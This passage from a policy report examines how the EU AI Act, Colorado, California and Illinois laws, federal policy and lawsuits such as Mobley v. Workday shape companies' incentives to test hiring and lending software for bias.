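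Older systems may be exempt for much longer. A vendor that sells the first copy of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. This exception spares companies from reassessing products that customers already use, but it gives vendors a reason not to redesign a flawed model. The exception will probably matter less for tools built on language models, which vendors change more often.

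### One standard out of many

Harmonised standards are voluntary and are meant to turn the Act's general duties into detailed instructions, such as how to examine a dataset for bias. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, once the Official Journal of the EU lists a standard, systems that follow it receive a legal presumption of conformity. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers.

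The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. By then the EU had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, and the rest were still in development.

That standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite and not specific to any sector. According to Digital Policy Alert, it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give the same presumption. A vendor can follow EN 18286 to organise its testing, but no harmonised standard yet covers how to measure bias or how accurate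 a tool should be. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists risk management, data quality and human oversight among the subjects of the standards in development.

These documents will strongly influence what counts as an adequate test, so it matters who writes them. If vendors' staff dominate a committee, they may prefer tests that their own products already pass, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether this has happened without knowing who took part. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined a complaint about the transparency of the process and the mix of experts on the drafting committee. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the outcome on 27 November.

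### Using sensitive data to test for bias

EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so an auditor can compare men and women under the ordinary data protection rules.

Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment added to the Act, allows companies to process special categories when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. An earlier provision allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers deployers, and providers of other AI systems and models. It already applies, so a bank can test its credit model well before December 2027. The company must meet several conditions:

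- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The company limits reuse of the data, protects it with measures such as pseudonyms, and records who has access.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if the retention period ends.
- It records why it needed the data.

The ban on sharing could cause problems for outside auditors, because the article does not make clear whether an auditor counts as another party. A cautious bank would run the calculations itself while the auditor checked the code and the totals for each group. Once the data is deleted, a later auditor cannot repeat the test, so the bank should keep the code and the totals, provided nobody could identify an applicant from them.

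### Did the Act create the audits that researchers expected?

Soon after the Commission proposed the Act, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) argued in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* that the Act amounted to a Europe-wide system of AI auditing under another name. They compared self-assessment to an internal audit, a notified body's assessment to an external audit, and post-market monitoring to continuous auditing. The comparison to an external audit is loose, because a notified body works for the provider that hires it.

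They thought the proposal was a good start but identified seven areas that needed more work. The final law has dealt with some of their criticisms:

| Criticism in 2021 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Datasets had to be complete and free of errors, which is unrealistic | They must be so "to the best extent possible" |
| The high-risk list left out insurance premiums | It includes life and health insurance, but no other kinds |
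| The proposal did not say how long to keep logs | At least six months |
| Providers had no guidance on choosing between conflicting measures of fairness | The Act does not choose one, and most of the standards are unfinished |
| Most providers of listed systems would check themselves | Hiring, credit and insurance providers still do |

Outside assessors also have a smaller role than Mökander and colleagues expected. The researchers read the proposal as requiring assessment by a notified body for any listed system that had no harmonised standards to follow. On that reading, almost every hiring tool would have needed such an assessment because the standards are missing. Under the current law, a hiring vendor assesses its own tool whether or not standards exist.

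### Is self-assessment good enough?

Mökander and colleagues worried that companies under pressure to innovate might not behave well without oversight, and that the public would not learn how a provider had reached its conclusion. A vendor loses sales if it fails its own tool, and may never be inspected if it passes it. The records from pymetrics suggest that even a company with a serious testing programme can miss gaps that outsiders later find.

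In 2021 the Commission replied that providers are best placed to fix problems early in development, and that expertise in AI auditing was only beginning to emerge. The first point convincingly supports internal checks, but it doesn't justify relying on them alone. The second is fair as long as qualified auditors remain scarce. New York's experience also shows that requiring outside audits is not enough.

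The Act gives regulators ways to check a vendor's work. They can demand its documents and fine it for misleading answers. Public bodies that enforce discrimination law can obtain the documents through the regulator. If a company builds a hiring tool on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office is the supervisor and can enter the company's premises, order access to the system and appoint independent auditors.

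These powers will deter few companies unless regulators use them often. If a regulator inspected a random 5% of hiring tools each year, a given tool would have only about a 40% chance of being inspected within ten years. Mökander and colleagues suggested publishing the conformity assessments or ordering occasional audits by independent third parties. Occasional audits are probably the better compromise, because they would make vendors take self-assessment more seriously without requiring a notified body for every tool.

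### Are the rules still too heavy?

The opposite complaint is that the Act costs too much for what it achieves. The European Commission (2025) presented its proposal to amend the Act as part of a programme to reduce regulatory burdens and make Europe more competitive. According to the final amendment, compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. Small companies may now use a simplified form for their technical documentation and meet some quality management requirements in a simpler way. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already give equivalent protection, so that manufacturers can skip the duplicate requirement.

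Manufacturers of medical devices have the best case for further cuts to the Act's requirements. Medical device law already requires the developer of the hip-fracture detector to manage risks, keep technical files and satisfy a notified body. The amendment removed most machinery from the Act's direct scope but kept medical devices under it. The argument for keeping them there is that the Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and that companies can cover both laws with one quality management system. The hip-fracture detector's trouble with abnormal hips shows why it can be worth checking for those risks separately.

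The argument is weaker for hiring software, because no earlier EU product law required anyone to test it before sale. If a CV-scoring tool rejects an applicant before December 2027, the applicant can still rely on data protection and discrimination law, but because of the delay, the AI Act will not yet have required the vendor to look for bias or to keep the logs that could help the applicant prove it.

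## What do other US laws now expect?

Outside New York City, US law rarely requires companies to audit the software they use to choose employees or borrowers. If a company does test its software, the results can become evidence in a lawsuit or regulatory investigation. Suppose employers in New York City and Los Angeles buy the same CV-scoring tool. If New York City's law covers the tool, the New York employer breaks the law by skipping the audit, even if the tool is fair. The Los Angeles employer can skip it without penalty, but if a rejected applicant sues, the court can ask what the employer did to check for bias.

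A law that requires audits applies even to companies that nobody has complained about. If a law only treats testing as evidence, a company's reason to test depends on how much it fears a lawsuit. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that used some of both approaches, then replaced it in 2026 with one that doesn't require testing.

### What Colorado planned to require

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about jobs, loans, insurance, housing, health care and some other services. It required a deployer to:

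- run a risk management programme, which had to be reasonable in light of a recognised framework such as ISO/IEC 42001
- complete an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification
- review each system at least once a year to make sure it was not causing discrimination
- notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that it had

Developers had to tell deployers how they had tested a system for performance and discrimination before selling it. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could avoid the risk programme and the impact assessment under certain conditions.

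The act set no minimum impact ratio. It also let deployers do all the work themselves, without an outside auditor, so the annual review was closer to an internal audit than to New York's independent audit.

It also gave companies some legal protection for testing. If the attorney general sued, the court would presume that a company had used reasonable care if it had met these duties. A company also had a defence if it found a violation through an internal review or adversarial testing, corrected it, and otherwise followed a recognised risk framework. But these protections applied only in the attorney general's cases, not when a rejected applicant sued under ordinary discrimination law.

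The duty to report weakened the incentive to test. A bank that tested its loan model thoroughly might have to report itself, and it could avoid this by doing a superficial review. The attorney general could demand that review and object to it, but only after deciding to look at that bank.

None of this ever took effect. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 it replaced the act.

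### What the new act dropped and kept

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision in much the same fields, but it mainly gives people information and a way to challenge the result.

| Duty of the deployer | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management programme | Yes | No |
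| Impact assessment | Every year and after major changes | No |
| Annual review for discrimination | Yes | No |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | No |
| Notice before the decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | The main reasons and the system's role | A description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
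| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores or predictions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

A rejected applicant can also ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of the personal data it used. The human reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the tool's output. A recruiter who glances at the score and confirms the rejection would not meet these requirements.

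These rights help people whose records contain mistakes, such as the woman a data-gathering program confused with an alleged offender. They are much less useful against bias. If a tool gives women lower scores than equally qualified men, every fact in a woman's file may be correct, and she can't see anyone else's score.

Colorado's act probably affects employers most. Health care providers are largely exempt, except when they make employment decisions. Medical devices that the FDA oversees are also largely exempt. Insurers already subject to the state's rules on external data and algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Lenders can use the notices that federal law requires if those notices also contain the information Colorado requires.

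Vendors still have some duties that would help an auditor. They must tell deployers about a tool's known limitations and risks, explain how to monitor it, and give notice of updates likely to affect its results. Vendors and deployers must both keep records for at least three years, and these may include version numbers and change logs.

### Sharing the blame in Colorado

The 2026 act still gives companies one indirect reason to test. If an applicant wins a case under the state's discrimination laws, the vendor and the employer share the fault according to what each did. The act also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination.

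Suppose a vendor tests its tool and finds that raising the cut-off from 60 to 75 lowers women's impact ratio from 0.90 to 0.65. The vendor warns its customers in writing, but one employer sets the cut-off at 75 anyway and loses a discrimination case. The vendor's test is good evidence that most of the fault lies with the employer, and without the test the vendor would have had no warning to point to.

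Government enforcement may be a weaker incentive. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the act's own duties, and he must generally allow 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York City's regulator missed most problems even at the 32 companies it reviewed, and Colorado's law is broader, covering a whole state and several industries.

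### The unfinished rules

The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on disclosure, correction and human review by 1 January 2027. According to his office's web page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office released a first draft on 11 August 2026 and a revised draft on 6 October, then held a public hearing on 26 October. The final rules had not been issued when the hearing took place.

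The most important part for employers is the test of whether software "materially influenced" a decision. New York lets employers judge for themselves how much weight they give a score. Colorado's revised draft takes a different approach, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce. If a decision-maker reviewed the software's output about a person and made a decision consistent with it, the draft presumes that the software influenced the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption, for instance with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

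Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful recruiter may reach the same conclusion as the software for separate reasons. That is true, but the employer can test this much more easily than the applicant can. It could have its recruiters judge 200 applications without seeing the scores. If they reject 150, including 145 that the software would also have rejected, the employer could reasonably argue that the scores made little difference. If they reject only 90, the software is probably causing many of the rejections.

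The draft would also let people obtain their own final score or ranking on request, according to Crenshaw. She wants companies to disclose only the kinds of data behind it. Access to scores could help outside auditors. A campaign group could ask several hundred rejected applicants to request their scores and donate them, along with their race and sex. The sample would be biased, because people who suspect discrimination are more likely to volunteer and successful applicants would be missing. But it could still show, for example, that applicants with similar qualifications received very different scores, which an investigator could follow up.

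Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for more time to comply. The Chamber wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties under them. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

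### The xAI lawsuit

The AI company xAI added to the uncertainty in April 2026 by suing to block the 2024 act. On 27 April, a federal court issued a temporary order against enforcing it, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the attorney general also confirmed he would not enforce the act over the summer.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the suit could also delay the new act. The case was still ongoing in October, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). The requirements for risk programmes and impact assessments that xAI originally faced no longer exist, so it's unclear how much of the suit applies to the new act. A company in Colorado would be unwise to assume that the case will postpone its duties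 beyond 1 January.

### California makes testing count in court

Employment rules from California's civil rights regulator, which took effect on 1 October 2025, make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to discrimination claims. The rules do not require employers to test their automated systems, but if they do, the test's quality, scope, date and results are also relevant, as is the employer's response to the results. Employers must also keep data from these systems for four years.

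The quality of the test matters because an employer could otherwise defend itself with almost any certificate. The 2020 audit of pymetrics would probably have been useful evidence that the vendor took the four-fifths rule seriously. But an applicant's lawyer could point out that the auditors had not tested combinations of race and sex or followed real applicants, and that the tool had changed since. An employer with recent results for its own applicants and cut-off would have a stronger defence. Even a good test is not a complete defence, because the court still has to decide whether the tool discriminated.

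The state's privacy agency has written separate rules, whose requirements for automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that these requirements cover only technology that makes a significant decision without human involvement. They do not apply if a recruiter understands the score, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Colorado's act could still apply to the same employer if the score affected who got the job.

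Businesses covered by the California rules must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human. A hiring tool is exempt if the employer uses it solely to assess whether applicants can do the job and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. To support this exemption, an employer should have a validation study and a comparison of groups, although the rules let the employer choose the tests.

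The privacy agency's rules also require a business to do a risk assessment before it starts using such technology for significant decisions. The business has to weigh the benefits against the risks to people's privacy, and may count discrimination among those risks. For uses that began before 2026, the assessment is due by the end of 2027. This is closer to the impact assessment that Colorado dropped than to an audit, because nobody has to calculate an impact ratio. The auditing laws that California passed in September 2026 regulate auditors but don't require companies to hire one.

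Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in decisions such as hiring and promotion. The Act does not require employers to test for this effect, but they can hardly know whether they comply unless they compare outcomes between groups.

| Law | Does it order a bias test? | Why might a company test anyway? |
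|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2026 act | No | To show that another company was more at fault |
| California's employment rules | No | Testing, or its absence, is relevant to a discrimination claim |
| California's privacy rules | No, but they require a risk assessment | To support the exemption for hiring tools |
| Illinois's employment law | No | The employer may be liable for discriminatory effects |

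### What the federal retreat changes

At the federal level, companies now have less reason to test for disparate impact. After Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 and the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion on Title VII, an employer could reasonably conclude that the risk of a federal investigation into unequal selection rates has fallen sharply.

But judges do not have to follow the opinion, and only Congress or the courts can remove disparate impact from Title VII. Applicants must still file a complaint with the federal employment commission before suing, but they can sue even if the commission decides not to act.

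Private lawyers are more likely to take cases that could pay well, and a retailer that rejects 200,000 applicants a year is a much more attractive target than a firm that rejects 50. With the federal retreat, small employers therefore probably lose more of their incentive to test than large ones do.

Lenders have lost more of their federal incentive to look for less discriminatory models, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau changed the rule itself. A court could still interpret the Equal Credit Opportunity Act differently, but the Act protects lenders that relied in good faith on an official rule, even if the rule is later withdrawn or found invalid. A bank that stops looking for such models may therefore be safe from federal claims over loans it makes while the rule is in force.

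State law limits how far lenders can rely on this. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. She alleged, among other things, that Earnest had failed to test its lending model for disparate impact. No Massachusetts statute required the company to commission an AI audit. She relied on general consumer protection and lending laws, which shows that a regulator can penalise a company for failing to test its model even without an audit law.

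Disparate treatment also remains illegal everywhere. Federal agencies still say they oppose the use of model inputs that stand in for race, which auditors can check for. But tests that start from unequal results, which the company must then justify, have lost federal support.

### What a lawsuit can uncover

An audit law usually specifies what a company must publish, but in a lawsuit each side can demand relevant records from the other during discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. An applicant's lawyers might obtain scores, hiring decisions, test results and emails about the cut-off, and question the people who chose it. New York City's published audits summarise test results but do not include internal emails or staff testimony.

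In *Mobley v. Workday*, such a case was brought against the vendor of the hiring software instead of the employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because its software allegedly did part of their applicant screening.

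In May 2025, the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Two months later, she ordered Workday to identify the customers that had enabled the AI features of HiredScore, a company Workday had bought. Outsiders can rarely find out which employers use a particular tool. These early rulings did not decide whether Workday's software discriminates, and the company denies that it does.

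In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, two job applicants seek a different kind of disclosure. They argue that Eightfold, which collects information about candidates and scores their fit for a job, is producing consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That law gives people the right to see reports about them and dispute mistakes. Eightfold disputes the claims. The argument can succeed without proof of discrimination, so it could give applicants access to files that a bias claim would not.

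Even if the argument succeeds, each applicant would see only their own file, so someone would still have to combine many files to measure a gap between groups. Discovery can provide the combined data, but judges often let companies keep such evidence confidential, and cases may settle before the public learns what the data showed. Lawsuits also start only after someone suspects harm. Litigants can investigate one tool more deeply than most auditors do, but lawsuits are a poor way to check hundreds of tools.

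### Does testing create evidence against the tester?

Company lawyers sometimes advise against testing because the results may help someone who sues the company. Suppose an employer finds that its tool passes Black applicants at 70% of the rate for white applicants, and keeps using it for a year. An applicant who sues can demand the test results. The employer can no longer say it didn't know about the gap, and a jury may suspect it left the gap in place on purpose.

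Fixing the gap can also create legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The city had treated people differently because of race without strong enough evidence that the exam was unlawful. A company that cancels a hiring round after seeing the results by race could face a similar claim.

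Avoiding the test does not remove the evidence, because the employer still has the applications, scores and decisions, and often has a legal duty to keep them. If it has data on applicants' race and sex, or an expert can estimate them, the applicant's side can calculate the same ratio. The employer then learns about any gap from its opponent, after another year of rejected applicants has added to the possible damages. In California, it may also have to explain why it did not test for one.

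*Ricci* is also a reason to test early. The court accepted that an employer can consider how to make a test fair to all groups before anyone takes it. A company that compares several models before launch and picks one that predicts well with a smaller gap between groups is in a stronger legal position than one that changes results afterwards. The company should record the business reasons for its choice and avoid different cut-offs for different races, which Title VII forbids.

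The case for testing is weaker when the records are poor. An employer with 40 applicants and no data on race may face little risk of a statistical claim, so testing could create evidence that would not otherwise exist. The case is also weaker for a vendor in Colorado, because the vendor must disclose its tool's known limitations and will know of fewer if it never tests.

Some companies have their lawyers commission the audit so that they can claim legal privilege over it. Privilege may protect the lawyers' advice, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts. A company also generally cannot rely on part of a test in its defence while keeping the rest secret, so an employer that wants credit for testing under California's rules should expect the other side to read the report.

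US lending law partly solves this problem by letting a lender keep the results of some voluntary self-tests confidential if it takes appropriate action to correct any likely violation it finds. The protection covers tests that create new information, such as sending fictitious borrowers to a branch, but not analyses of existing loan files, which auditors usually rely on to examine a credit model. Lawmakers could extend the protection to those analyses while still giving applicants access to the underlying records. Lenders would then have less reason to avoid the analyses, and an applicant's expert could still look for violations independently.
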